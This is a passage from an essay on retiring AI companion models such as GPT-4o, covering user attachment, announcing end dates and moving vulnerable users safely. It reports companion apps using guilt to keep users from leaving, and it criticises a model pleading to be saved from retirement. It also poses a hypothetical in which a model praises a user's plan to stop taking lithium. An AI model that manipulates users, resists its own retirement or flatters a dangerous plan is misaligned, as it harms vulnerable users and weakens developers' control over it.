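The design of a farewell matters, however. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used tactics such as guilt when users tried to leave. OpenAI made its own mistake when it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration, as Wu recounts. A model should not plead to be saved, and its developer should not turn its retirement into entertainment. Even a tender farewell may not bring closure. Li promised her companion on their last day that she would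 find him again, then searched other platforms without success.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer an explanation for searches like hers. They read about 800 Reddit posts on the end of AI companionships, mostly after app changes or the users' own decisions. People who thought the loss was reversible tended to get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves more often found closure. People who choose to leave are probably more ready to, which could explain much of the difference. Even so, the researchers' advice to make endings explicit seems sound.

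That advice conflicts with the case for keeping a retired model's weights and treating the decision to retire it as open to revision. A vague promise that GPT-4o might return one day could keep its most attached users waiting for years. OpenAI had already given them reason to hope by restoring it in August 2025. A developer can limit this problem by stating what would have to change for the model to return and when it will next review the decision, and by saying so plainly if it decides not to bring the model back.

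Finally, a developer can close a model to new users and leave it open to existing ones, as Replika's company did when it restored the old companions. This keeps new users from becoming attached and spares existing users a sudden loss. It suits a model with a modest fault, but not one that mainly harms the people most attached to it, because they would still have access.

### When attachment should change the decision

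Attachment is a reason to delay withdrawal when keeping the model does slow, limited harm and losing it suddenly could do more. In the favourable case among the invented figures used earlier, retiring GPT-4o prevents 63 serious episodes a year among 800,000 users, or about 16 every three months. Three more months of notice would prevent more episodes than it allowed if it spared more than 16 people, or one user in 50,000, an episode brought on by the loss. For a model ten times as harmful, the notice would have to spare about 160.

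During the delay, the developer should also close the model to new users immediately, tell existing users the final date, and help them find other support. OpenAI retired GPT-4o six months after restoring it, but announced the date so late that users could not use most of that time to prepare.

When the danger is too great to delay withdrawal, users' attachment should affect how the developer withdraws the model. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has talked to the model every night for six weeks, and it is now praising her plan to stop taking lithium. The developer should not leave her with that model for another three months. But if the model disappears overnight, she may lose her only confidant in the middle of a manic episode. It would be better to move her to a safer model immediately, tell her about the change and the reason for it, keep her conversations, and offer her a way to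 reach a human being. She may be angry, and she may leave for another chatbot, so human help matters more than the quality of the replacement.

Attachment is a reason to act sooner when a model is new and its developer has good grounds to suspect a serious fault. With every month of waiting, more people become attached to the model, so withdrawing it later would hurt more of them. OpenAI first tried to withdraw GPT-4o more than a year after releasing it. Pausing a new model for a few weeks to test the suspicion would disappoint people who have only just started using it, and most of them would still have somewhere else to turn.
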